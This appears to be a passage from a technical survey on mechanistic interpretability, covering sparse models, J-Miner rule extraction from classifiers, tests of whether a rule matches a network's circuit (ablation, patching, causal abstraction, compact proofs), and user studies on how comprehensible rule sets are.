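The main disadvantage of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models, and they have not managed to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

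To study models that already exist, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. When they changed the quote type in the sparse model from double to single and used a bridge to apply the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to output a single quotation mark. A similar edit to a signal for lines that should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These edits suggest that the models represent some of the same information, but not that the ordinary model uses the same nine-edge circuit.

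Sparsity is cheaper to add after training if it applies only to attention. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, give every link between two tokens a gate that is either open or closed. Further training closes as many gates as possible while keeping the prediction error below a set limit, and a penalty adjusts automatically to hold it there. They tested the method on models with up to 7 billion parameters:

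| Model | Parameters | Error before | Error after | Attention links still in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo | 7 billion | 2.24 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

The increases in error correspond to about 2% higher perplexity for GPT-2 and 5% for OLMo. GPT-2 used fewer than ten links per head in a text of 64 tokens. Draye and colleagues needed up to four times fewer heads than before, and up to 100 times fewer connections between components, to account for 90% of a model's preference for the right answer on a task. On a copying task, the heads that remained in GPT-2 showed the induction pattern from the copying program.

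Fewer links make it easier to see which tokens a head reads, but the condition that opens a gate is still a product of two long vectors, and the MLPs are as dense as before. The circuit is smaller, but someone still has to work out the rules it follows.

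## Short rules for a transformer's decisions

Decompiling a transformer into a program means reproducing every step that matters to its output. A simpler approach is to pick a few of the model's internal variables and fit a short rule that predicts its decisions from them. The rule's conditions refer to internal states, as in decompositional extraction, but the way it combines them is fitted to the model's outputs, as in TREPAN. MechaRule also ties rules to internal activity, but its rules predict the effect of removing an activation rather than the model's decisions.

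Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) fit such rules to classifiers in *J-Miner*. (They are not the OpenAI researchers who trained sparse models.) For each of nine tasks, such as recognizing spam or toxic comments, they fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a 0.8-billion-parameter language model. The prompt contains a text and the possible labels, and the model outputs a single label token.

### Naming internal states

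To give internal states readable names, J-Miner uses the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A small change to the residual stream in a middle layer changes the stream in the final layer, at the same position and at later ones. The lens approximates this effect with a matrix J, averaged over many texts. For a state h, it computes

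scores = U norm(J h)

where norm is layer normalization and U is the matrix that turns the final stream into logits. The top scores belong to the words that this state, in an average context, makes the model most inclined to produce now or later. They need not occur in the text. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer.

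J-Miner turns these words into a rule as follows:

1. It applies the lens to every token of the text in a range of later layers, and keeps the three highest-scoring words each time.
2. It removes words that name the task or its labels, such as "spam" and "toxic". Each remaining word becomes a yes/no variable, which is active if the word appeared at any position in any of these layers.
3. It drops variables that are active on fewer than 3% of texts. It ranks the others by the gap between how often they are active on texts that the classifier gives one label and on texts that it gives the other.
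4. It keeps the top 16 and fits a rule to the classifier's answers.

Suppose "click" is active on 80% of the messages that the classifier labels spam and on 10% of the rest, a gap of 0.7. The rule "if 'click' is active, spam" agrees with the classifier on 80% of the first group and 90% of the second, or 85% on average. In general, the best rule for a single variable has an average agreement of ½ + gap/2, so the ranking puts the best single variables first. But the ranking doesn't account for overlap, so two variables with nearly the same information can both rank highly.

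The rule is either a Boolean formula or a scorecard. The formula combines at most five conditions with "and", "or" and "not". The scorecard gives each variable a weight, adds up the weights of the active variables and compares the total with zero.

### A scorecard with invented weights

This example uses variables from J-Miner's scorecard for sentiment, but the weights are invented. The total starts at 0.5. "Amazing" adds 2 and "happy" adds 1, while "bad" subtracts 3 and "worse" subtracts 1.5. The rule outputs "positive" if the total is above zero.

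| Review | Active variables | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | amazing, bad, worse | 0.5 + 2 − 3 − 1.5 = −2.0 | negative |
| B | amazing, worse | 0.5 + 2 − 1.5 = 1.0 | positive |
| C | none | 0.5 | positive |

Review A has the same active variables as a real example, "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", where the lens output at the word "soooo" was "amazing". The word "bad" decides Review A, because the scorecard total would be 1.0 without it. Review C counts as positive only because nothing was active. The formula "if NOT bad, positive" gives the same answers for all three reviews.

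### How closely the rules match the classifiers

On the six tasks with two labels, a single variable matches 76.7% of the classifiers' decisions on average, and 16 variables match 88.8%. For comparison, Gao and colleagues fitted scorecards in the same way to 16 words that occur in the texts. Every column of figures in the table except the first shows agreement with the classifier on new texts.

| Task | Classifier's accuracy | One variable | Formula, up to 5 conditions | Scorecard, 16 variables | Scorecard, 16 literal words |
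|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 98.0% | 95.0% | 98.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% |
| Sentiment of tweets | 90.5% | 69.8% | 81.8% | 84.3% | 62.3% |
| Formality | 94.8% | 83.3% | 94.0% | 95.3% | 78.7% |
| Film reviews | 94.5% | 76.0% | 83.3% | 89.5% | 69.8% |
| Toxicity | 85.5% | 77.8% | 89.5% | 90.5% | 61.0% |
| Sarcasm | 88.8% | 58.3% | 69.3% | 75.0% | 66.3% |

The short formulas average 86.0% fidelity, so a rule that fits on one line loses little here. Sarcasm is the hardest task, where even formulas with 64 variables reach only 82.8%. Results are mixed for tasks with more than two labels. On a hate-speech task, the scorecard matches 66.0% of decisions and the literal words match 65.3%.

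Like the GPT-2 test by Friedman and colleagues, these test sets contain equal numbers of both classes, which inflates precision. The spam scorecard disagrees with its classifier on 1.7% of test messages. If that rate held for both classes and the classifier flagged one message in 100, the scorecard's precision would be only about 37%.

The method also worked on five other models with up to about 4 billion parameters. In these models, 16 variables outperformed 16 words on all four tasks tested. In the Qwen family, average fidelity on these tasks was 89.9% at 0.8 billion parameters, 89.3% at 2 billion and 87.7% at 4 billion. The decline is small, and three models are too few to establish a trend.

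The classifiers misclassified 281 test examples. The scorecards reproduced about 90% of the correct outputs but only 66.2% of these errors, so an auditor would miss about a third of them. The literal words reproduced 50.9% of the errors. In a control, Gao and colleagues kept the same variables but fitted the weights to the correct labels instead of the classifier's outputs. These scorecards still reproduced 63.7% of the errors, and their overall fidelity was almost unchanged at 88.7%. Zhou's fidelity-accuracy dilemma hardly arises here, probably because the variables come from inside the classifier. If the classifier processes a text incorrectly, its internal states reflect the mistake, and a rule that uses those states is likely to repeat it.

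### How few variables are enough

The minimum variable budget is the smallest number of variables an allowed rule needs to match the classifier to a given standard. Gao and colleagues use the set cover problem to prove that finding this number is NP-hard. An example of set cover is choosing the fewest fire stations so that every house is near at least one.

The same problem arises for rules if each house is a text with label 1 and each station is a variable that is active on the houses near it. One extra text has label 0 and no active variables. For every house, a perfect rule must use a variable that is active on it, because otherwise the rule could not distinguish that house from the extra text. The smallest set of variables is therefore the smallest set of stations, and nobody knows a method that always finds it quickly.

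With a budget of one or two variables, it is still easy to try every option. To match 90% of decisions on the fitting data, a scorecard needs one variable for spam, two for toxicity, three for formality and at least three for each of the other three tasks. J-Miner's ranking does nearly as well as this exhaustive search. On new texts, its top pairs average 81.1%, compared with 82.1% for the best pairs from the search.

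These minimums depend on the method used to read the internal states. On four tasks, 16 variables from the Jacobian lens average 89.9%. A simpler lens, which applies the output matrix directly to the middle layers, averages 90.8%, and features from a sparse autoencoder average 91.7%. Quite different sets of variables fit about equally well, so a good fit doesn't show which variables the classifier uses. The main advantage of the Jacobian lens is that its variables have clearer names. Of its 64 selected variables, 63 are complete English words, compared with 24 for the simpler lens.

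The variables might also merely reflect a decision the model has already made. Some evidence against this is that, on three tasks, scorecards using only layer 14 match 83% to 89% of decisions, while the label read from the end of the prompt at that layer matches only 55% to 60%. But the model could already have classified the text at the text's own tokens and not yet moved the result to the end of the prompt.

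### What "NOT bad" means

Each variable is named after a word, but on average that word appears in the text in only 9.8% of the cases where the variable is active. Scorecards fitted only to activations where the word is absent are nearly as good as the full ones, at 88.6%. An auditor therefore can't check the condition "bad" by looking for the word, and has to run the classifier and the lens.

"NOT bad" is even easier to misread. It means that "bad" was never among the top three words at the positions and layers J-Miner inspected, not that the text is favourable or that the classifier found nothing bad in it. The word might have ranked fourth throughout. The classifier might have represented the same judgement as "awful", or as a concept that takes several tokens to name, which the basic lens can't detect. Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as approximate and incomplete. Conversely,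 a favourable review that calls a film "not bad at all" could activate "bad" and fail the condition.

A variable may be active without affecting the decision. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) notes that lens readings are observational and do not by themselves establish causes. Gao and colleagues went further by deleting the words at which the lens had read the most influential variable. The classifier's score moved in the direction the rule predicted in about 61% of cases, compared with 48% when they deleted the same number of random words. This is modest evidence that those words matter, but it does not isolate the variable's effect, because a deletion can change several variables at once.

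### Running a rule without the classifier

Running a scorecard without the classifier requires another source for the 16 variables. Gao and colleagues trained a small text model (33 million parameters), called the reader, to predict from the text which variables would be active in the classifier. The scorecard then applies its original weights to these predictions to calculate the answer.

They trained the reader in two ways. In the first, it learned only to predict the variables. In the second, joint training, it also learned to predict the classifier's probabilities for the two labels, through an extra output that they removed afterwards. They also trained a model of the same size to predict the label without variables or a rule.

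| Source of the answer | Agreement with the classifier | F1 score for the variables |
|---|---|---|
| Scorecard on the classifier's own states | 88.8% | – |
| Scorecard on the reader, variables only | 91.1% | 0.686 |
| Scorecard on the reader, joint training | 93.3% | 0.655 |
| Direct prediction of the label | 92.8% | – |

The scorecard agrees with the classifier more often when it runs on the reader's imperfect predictions than on the classifier's real states. The invented scorecard shows how this can happen. Suppose the classifier classifies review B as negative. The classifier's active variables, "amazing" and "worse", give a total of 1.0, so the scorecard disagrees. If the reader wrongly predicts that "bad" is also active, the total falls to −2.0 and the scorecard agrees.

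Errors of this kind were common. The jointly trained reader got all 16 variables right on only 17.1% of texts and averaged 4.2 errors per text. When its predictions changed a scorecard's total, they moved it toward the classifier's answer 91% of the time. They corrected 8.3% of the rules' decisions and introduced errors in 3.9%. On sarcasm, joint training raised agreement from 75.0% with the real states to 89.3%, but the F1 score for the variables was only 0.363.

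Joint training thus raised agreement with the classifier's answers without reproducing its internal evidence any better. An auditor who asked why the system called a headline sarcastic would get a list of active variables and an exact calculation, but many of those variables might not have been active in the classifier, even when the two gave the same answer.

### From labels to open-ended text

A classifier makes the same kind of decision about every text and has only a few possible outputs, whereas a language model generating free text selects from tens of thousands of tokens, and the relevant information changes from one token to the next. Sixteen yes/no variables can distinguish at most 65,536 situations, which is plenty for deciding whether a message is spam but far too few to describe everything that might affect the next word.

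The best-known attempt to describe next-word predictions with short rules is from 2024. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, built rules from the last few tokens of a text. Each rule keeps a token, drops it or replaces it with a wildcard. For "the tired dog", one rule looks up every "the … dog" in the training data, with any token in the gap, and predicts

probability of token t = (times t followed the pattern) / (times any token followed it)

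There are 378 such rules that use up to seven tokens of context. For each prediction, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's. The rule's most likely token matched the model's in 79% of cases for a model trained on simple children's stories and 68% for one trained on Wikipedia.

These figures are not comparable with J-Miner's 88.8%, because J-Miner fixes one rule for a task and applies it to new texts, whereas Nguyen chooses each rule after seeing the model's prediction. A single fixed rule, which uses the longest run of recent tokens found in the training data, matched only 57% of predictions for the stories and 44% for Wikipedia. Matching the top token becomes trivial with enough rules, since a set with one rule for every token in the vocabulary would always contain a match. Nguyen therefore also compared the rules' full probability distributions with the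 model's. Even the best rules put about 27% of the probability on the wrong tokens for the stories, and 39% for Wikipedia. Nguyen calls the result a description rather than an explanation, because it gives no way to predict which rule will apply.

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, used one formula for all words. It predicts the log-probability that a model gives a word from the word's frequency, its probability after the previous four words, and its similarity in meaning to the context. They fitted the weights separately for each model and stage of training. The formula explained up to 98% of the variance early in training, before the models had become good at their task. The fit then worsened, most of all in the largest models, which had up to 12 billion parameters, but the formula still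 explained at least half of the variance.

*What's in a Tree?* (Das, Cagnetta and colleagues, 2026) improves on n-gram models with tree-grams, which combine neighbouring tokens step by step in a tree-shaped network. On children's stories, tree-grams predict the next token about as well as the best available estimate allows for contexts of up to about eight tokens. Deep transformers do better with longer contexts, although Das and colleagues note that poor optimization of the tree-grams could explain the gap. They train tree-grams on text instead of extracting them from a transformer. Tree-grams also consist of learned vectors and matrices, so even one that matched a transformer perfectly would not provide readable rules.

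Rules that look up word sequences in the training data cannot account for some of a transformer's answers. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) used tasks in invented languages and searched eight large text collections for sequences that would lead to the intended answers. For the two tasks it reports on, the n-gram statistics did not support those answers. Nguyen had expected such rules to fail on requests such as a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics, and speculated that rules over categories of words might go further. Nguyen left open whether a correct and compact set of these broader rules exists.

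## Testing whether a rule describes the circuit

J-Miner's rules fitted well but did not identify the variables that its classifiers use, so a rule needs stronger tests than whether it fits well. The table lists five tests, roughly in order of strength.

| Test | What the rule has to do | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out inputs | Match the network's answers on new examples | Rare cases, and any difference in mechanism that leaves the answers unchanged |
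| Rare and adversarial inputs | Match its answers on inputs chosen to break the rule | Failures that the search doesn't reach, and the mechanism |
| Ablation | Name the parts that the behaviour depends on | What those parts compute |
| Patching | Predict the new answer when a part takes its value from another run | Patches that work by a route the network doesn't normally use |
| Proof | Hold for every input in a stated set | The mechanism, if the proof covers only the answers |

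Suppose a network adds one to 16-bit binary numbers, and someone proposes the rule "leave the first bit as it is". The rule is wrong only when the other 15 bits are all 1, which happens on two of the 65,536 inputs. A random test on 1,000 inputs has about a 97% chance of including neither. As with the rule that always answered "no", the rare cases need a separate test, in this case on inputs where a carry passes through many bits.

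### Two rules with the same answers

Choosing better inputs doesn't always help. Suppose a network reads four bits, a, b, c and d, and answers "yes" if an even number of them are 1. Two rules fit:

- Rule 1: check whether a = b and whether c = d. If the two results are the same, answer "yes".
- Rule 2: check whether a = c and whether b = d. If the two results are the same, answer "yes".

Both rules are right on all 16 inputs, so testing the answers can't tell them apart. Suppose researchers find a component that holds the first result, which is a = b under rule 1 and a = c under rule 2. If they ablate it by fixing its value at "yes", the network should be right on 8 of the 16 inputs under either rule. The rules differ on which 8, but a single ablation score doesn't show which inputs the network got right.

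Patching separates them with one pair of inputs:

| Run | a, b, c, d | a = b | c = d | a = c | b = d | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0, 0, 0, 0 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Donor | 0, 1, 0, 1 | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

The test copies the component from the donor run into the base run. Under rule 1, the component's value changes to "no" while c = d is still "yes", so the answer should become "no". Under rule 2, the component was "yes" in both runs, so the answer should stay "yes". A rule's interchange intervention accuracy, or interchange accuracy for short, is the share of such patches for which it predicts the network's answer.

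### Ablation scores depend on the method

An ablation score also depends on choices that look like technical details. The best-studied circuit in GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". The researchers who found it scored it by ablating everything else:

score = (logit of "Mary" − logit of "John", circuit only) / (the same difference in the full model)

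They reported a score of 87%. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the test with other reasonable choices. They ablated connections instead of whole components, used activations from another prompt instead of averages, and ablated at every token instead of only where the circuit's description allows it. Some of these variants gave scores above 100% or below zero. The variant that best represents the original hypothesis had a median well over 100%, meaning that the circuit's output favored the right name more strongly than the full model's did.

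The score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. If the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1, dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. Miller and colleagues found a large spread between prompts in the real circuit, so its good average comes partly from scores that are far too high balancing others that are far too low.

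A tiny transformer studied by Miller and colleagues shows why no single type of ablation is correct. The model, compiled from a program, calculates what share of the tokens so far are "x". The only useful information that one connection gives the attention head is each token's position. Replacing the connection's activity with zero destroys that information, so the connection seems to belong to the circuit. Replacing it with the activity from another text changes nothing, because the positions are the same in every text, so the connection seems unnecessary. Three automatic search methods had appeared to make mistakes on this model and one other, but all three were perfect when Miller and colleagues judged them against the circuit that matched the methods' type of ablation.

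An auditor therefore has to decide what the rule is meant to explain. For the sentence about John and Mary, zero ablation also tests the mechanism that makes the model produce a name at all. Replacing activations with their average over similar sentences leaves that mechanism in place and tests only the choice between the two names.

### Patches that open a new route

Patching is most likely to mislead when researchers train a direction to produce the effect they are looking for. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a network that has one input, x, and three hidden units with values x, 0 and x. The output is twice the second unit plus the third. Because the second unit is always 0, the output always equals the third unit, x. The first unit also equals x but has no effect on the output.

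Suppose we now patch along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the first two units. With a base input of 1 and a donor input of 5, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). The patch adds 2 to each of the first two units and gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This equals the donor's output, although the signal normally travels through neither unit. The first unit differs between the runs, and the patch transfers part of that difference to the second unit, which can affect the output.

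Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 small, on the task with two names. They trained it in the neurons of one MLP to swap the model's information about which name came first. Patching along it removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, but patching the whole MLP slightly increased that preference. The MLP has 3,072 neurons and writes to a stream with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity have no effect on anything later. When the researchers removed the part of their direction that lay in those dimensions, its effect fell to 13.5%. A direction trained in the residual stream passed the same check, with an effect of 140.7% before and 127.5% after. (Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.)

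Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the practical cases to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The toy network gives the objection some support, since Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that one can rotate its hidden layer so that the "illusory" direction becomes the one that carries the signal. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix the activity of separate components, so the objection seems weaker there. Either way, patching the whole component and removing the inert part of a direction are checks that are easy to run.

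### When the translation does the work

A patching test needs a translation between the network's activations and the variables in the rule. These translations are usually linear, like the trained directions above, but causal abstraction, the theory behind the test, doesn't require them to be. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it if the translation is unrestricted.

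Two of the assumptions explain how this can happen. Every layer must keep enough information to recover the input, and some hidden state must produce each possible answer. A flexible translation can then recover the input, compute the answer the algorithm would give after the patch, and map it to a hidden state that produces that answer. The network contributes little beyond storing the input and turning the chosen state into an answer.

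Flexible translations can also be learned in practice. On the task with two names, they reached an interchange accuracy of 100% on language models with random weights. On a version of the four-bit task that used vectors instead of bits, they exceeded 80% on an untrained network. But the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists. For an algorithm that stores the first of the four inputs, even the non-linear translations in the main experiment stayed near 50%.

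One safeguard is to fit the same kind of translation to an untrained copy of the network. If it scores well there too, the score on the trained network means little. Allowing only linear translations also helps, but then the test will miss any variable that the network stores non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how flexible the translation should be. Testing on new inputs is not enough on its own, as the "dog"/"cat" direction that failed on "fox"/"owl" showed.

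### Several explanations for one behaviour

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the usual tests single out one explanation. They trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping them small enough to list every candidate explanation. One network has two hidden layers of three units and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Several formulas compute XOR, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a".

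The researchers found no unique explanation at any stage. Different parts of the network each reproduced its behaviour perfectly on their own, and each part could be validly interpreted as logic gates in several ways. When the researchers started from candidate algorithms instead, more than one algorithm reached an interchange accuracy of 100%, and a single algorithm did so in several places in the network.

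If the tests can't tell several explanations apart, an auditor who only wants predictions doesn't necessarily have to choose between them. Méloux and colleagues suggest that one could accept any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour or lets people control it. But an auditor who wants to report how the network reached a decision would have to choose. The experiments used tiny networks, so they don't establish how many explanations a language model's circuits allow.

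In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two models share an explanation without choosing what that explanation is. They make variants of each model by altering parts outside its circuit, which should leave its algorithm unchanged. They then check whether a variant's internal states are closer to those of its parent or to those of the other model. If the two models use the same algorithm, the parent and the other model should be closer equally often, which gives a score of 1. The score is 0 when the parent is always closer.

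The method was calibrated on six hand-written programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count its numbers. Each program had 100 transformers, all at least 96% accurate. Pairs of different sorting programs scored 0.43 on average, and a sorting program paired with a counting program scored 0.01. On the task with two names, GPT-2 and Pythia models scored 0.13 against each other on average, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. Other researchers had already found different circuits in the two families.

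An auditor could use such a score to decide whether the rules for a small model might also apply to a larger one, or to check a model after retraining. But computing the score requires knowing which parts lie outside the circuit, so any mistake in finding the circuit carries over to the score.

### Checking every step

The tests so far mostly judge a rule by the network's final answer. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, also compare the steps in between. They divide the network and the proposed program into matching stages and define translations in both directions, from activations to symbols and back. The program then has to meet four conditions, or axioms, each up to a small error rate:

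1. After any number of stages, the network's translated state equals the program's state.
2. Each stage of the program, given the network's actual translated state, produces the network's next one.
3. Replacing the network's first stages with the program's leaves the final answer unchanged.
4. Replacing any single stage leaves the final answer unchanged.

The second and fourth conditions test stages one at a time, which isn't enough, because errors can add up. If each of ten stages is wrong on 5% of inputs, the whole program could be wrong on as many as half of them.

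The main example is a two-layer transformer that predicts whether a 2-SAT formula can be true. Each formula has ten clauses, such as "x₁ or not x₂", and up to five variables, and it is true only when all ten clauses are true. The network is right on 99.76% of new formulas. Its first layer gathers the two parts of each clause. In the second layer, 34 neurons respond to formulas that are true under particular assignments of true and false to the variables. There are 32 possible assignments. If any of these neurons fires strongly enough, the network outputs "yes".

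Palumbo and colleagues described the neurons in two ways. In the simpler description, each neuron fires if the formula is true under at least one assignment on a short list. The other uses decision trees, in which some assignments can count against firing. The error rates (upper confidence limits) are as follows.

| Check on the first two stages | Simple lists | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted pattern of active neurons is wrong | 30.9% | 18.2% |
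| Substituting the program changes the answer | 0.29% | 1.28% |
| The same, without boosting the neurons | 13.5% | 24.9% |

The simple lists predict the neurons much less accurately but preserve the answers slightly better. One firing neuron is enough for a "yes", so many mistakes about individual neurons don't change the answer. An auditor who tested only the answers would have chosen the simple lists, even though they describe the neurons less accurately.

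The last row of the table shows that the results depend heavily on the translation. A neuron counts as active above 0.5, but the researchers set active neurons to 2 when they put the program's result back into the network. At the lower strength, the program changed many more answers. In a network that does modular addition, the error for one internal stage rose from almost zero to 100% when Palumbo and colleagues rounded its values to one decimal place instead of grouping values with the same later effect. Passing the axioms therefore means little unless the report also states the translations.

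The axioms also don't remove every ambiguity. If a network stores 1/x and the program stores x, every patch that changes one changes the other, so interchange accuracy can't distinguish them. The axioms can distinguish them only if the translation must be simple, for example linear.

### Testing a trained network against a specification

With a formal specification, the rules exist before anyone looks inside the network. Lu, Schmidt and Zhao, in *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?*, tested a two-layer transformer in this way. It adds one to binary numbers of 8 to 24 bits, and theoretical work on transformers provides a program for the task. For each position, the program has three steps:

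1. Retrieve the input bit.
2. Set the carry to 1 if all the bits to the right are 1.
3. Output 1 if the bit and the carry differ, and 0 otherwise.

For 0111, the first bit is 0 and its carry is 1, so the first output bit is 1, and the full result is 1000.

Lu and colleagues searched for one direction per variable in each attention block and MLP. At 16 bits, the best interchange accuracies were 98% for the input bit, 96% for the carry and 97% for the output, where chance is 50%. Under the program, attention should retrieve the input bit and MLPs should compute the carry and the output, and the best locations matched this. On an untrained network, all three accuracies were at chance. When they applied the same specification to a network trained to subtract one, accuracy was still 97% for the input bit but fell to about chance for the carry and the output.

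For thousands of training steps, the network was perfect on its training examples but failed on new ones, and the lowest of the three scores reached only about 56%. All three scores rose above 95% as the network began to succeed on new numbers. The test can therefore distinguish the prescribed program from memorization, at least in this case.

Other parts of the evidence are weaker. In one control, the researchers changed step 3 to "and" or "or", and the output score fell to chance. A network that adds correctly would probably fail this control however it worked inside, since its answers don't follow the altered rule. The scores for the bit and the carry didn't change, which is puzzling because the paper defines interchange accuracy by the final output, and the altered step should change the predictions for that output. The test of the longest carry is also narrow, because only two 16-bit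 inputs carry into the first bit, and every pair that tests it, in training or evaluation, must include one of them.

### Shorter proofs from better explanations

A proof covers every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody thought to test. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy, using an explanation of the network to shorten the proof. They trained 151 transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies what it attends to.

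The simplest proof is to run the network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network. A shorter proof relies on how the head combines its inputs. If the network is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on sequences that mix them. Even shorter proofs rely on the whole explanation and involve checking only pairs of numbers.

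| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| At most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Pairs of numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The last proof needs about 67 million times fewer operations than the first, but its guarantee is much weaker. Because it must allow for the worst possible behavior from whatever the explanation omits, it can't rule out failure on 30% of inputs, even though the networks don't fail that often. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation that replaces the unexplained parts with the most damaging values possible. Using worst-case values removes the choice between zeros and averages that made the scores for the GPT-2 circuit so variable.

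An explanation can be graded by both the length of the proof and the strength of its guarantee, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for this purpose. Some evidence suggests that this grade reflects the quality of the explanation. Among the shorter proofs, guarantees tended to be stronger for networks whose attention came closer to depending only on the size of each number.

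The main obstacle is the accumulation of small errors with no known structure. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 independent effects, each either +0.1 or −0.1. Their sum is typically about 1, but anyone proving a bound must assume it could be 10 unless they can show that the effects partly cancel. Gross and colleagues had this problem with their single attention head. The product of the matrices that determine attention is very close to a simple matrix in which only a number's size matters. But when they simplified each matrix separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combine, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful.

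Multiplying out the matrices solves the problem in this case but makes the proof longer. A larger model has many more places where errors can combine, and Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short, readable reason why the errors don't build up. Their networks also lack MLPs and layer normalization. They suggest replacing worst-case proofs with estimates for the typical case, which would give up the guarantee for rare inputs.

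## Whether an auditor can use the rules

A rule that passes every patching test is no use to an auditor who misreads it. "Comprehensible" can mean that a rule set is short, that a person understands its terms, or that a person does some task better with it. A rule can meet one of these standards without meeting the others. "If feature 411 is active, escalate the message" is short, but nobody can apply it without knowing what feature 411 responds to. Diederich's rule about "percent", "product" and "interest" uses familiar words, but it doesn't help a reader guess which articles the classifier will get wrong. Most research on rule extraction measured only length, which a program can count.

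In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) call one model more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases. They treat agreement with existing knowledge separately. Their example is a model in which the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones, which is easy to apply but hard to believe. An auditor should want to see such a rule if the network follows it, so a method that favours believable rules could hide the most important findings.

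### What user studies measured

Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues tested business students who had never used decision tables, trees or rules in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011). The students classified cases, checked statements against a classifier and judged whether two classifiers were equivalent. *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2014) summarizes the results. The students were faster, more accurate and more confident with tables than with trees or rules. Larger classifiers made them slower, less accurate and less confident. Audits consist largely of logical questions, such as whether a classifier agrees with a statement, and these were considerably harder for the students than classifying a case.

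Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues ran a larger survey for *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (2016). It had 98 questions and 69 respondents, 52 of whom answered every question. The respondents were data-mining experts, students and other IT specialists. They worked with small trees, with at most 11 leaves, that sort animals into classes such as birds and mammals.

| Task | What the respondent did | Correct answers |
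|---|---|---|
| Classify | Find the class of an animal | 97.6% |
| Validate | Check a statement against the tree | 96.0% |
| Explain | Find which properties would have to change to give another class | 87.7% |
| Discover | Find a property that is unusual for a class, such as a bird that doesn't fly | 72.8% |

The last task is the closest to an auditor's search for odd cases. Experts got 89% of these questions right and students 64%, although the students had all taken at least an introductory data-mining course. Studies that test only students may therefore underestimate what a trained auditor can do. But even the experts made mistakes, on trees far smaller than most of the rule sets extracted from networks.

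### Size as a measure

In the same survey, the strongest influence on task performance was what Piltaver and colleagues call question depth, the depth of the deepest leaf that a person has to reach to answer a particular question. More leaves also slowed people down, but mainly when the question wasn't trivial. The number of leaves was more closely related to how difficult people thought a tree was. When respondents rated 11 trees for difficulty, the number of leaves had a correlation of 0.97 with the average rating, compared with 0.57 for the depth of the tree.

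The work of reading a decision tree depends on the question as well as the tree's size. If a tree has 512 leaves, all nine tests deep, a reader needs only nine tests to classify one applicant, but may have to inspect hundreds of leaves to find out whether the tree ever refuses an applicant with a guarantor.

Presentation also made a large difference. On a scale that runs to 3 for "much more comprehensible", respondents rated a tree with 4 leaves an average of 1.92 points above one with 10. They rated meaningful names 1.54 points above meaningless ones, and a drawn tree 2.31 points above plain text. An auditor could therefore gain as much from a better display as from a much shorter rule set, at least with trees this small.

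Freitas argued in a 2014 position paper that size alone is too simple a measure. According to a 2014 paper by Piltaver and colleagues, one of the problems Freitas raised is that a tree's structure can force it to include irrelevant conditions and repeat whole subtrees. An irrelevant condition adds as much to a node count as any other, even though a reader who takes it seriously will misunderstand the classifier.

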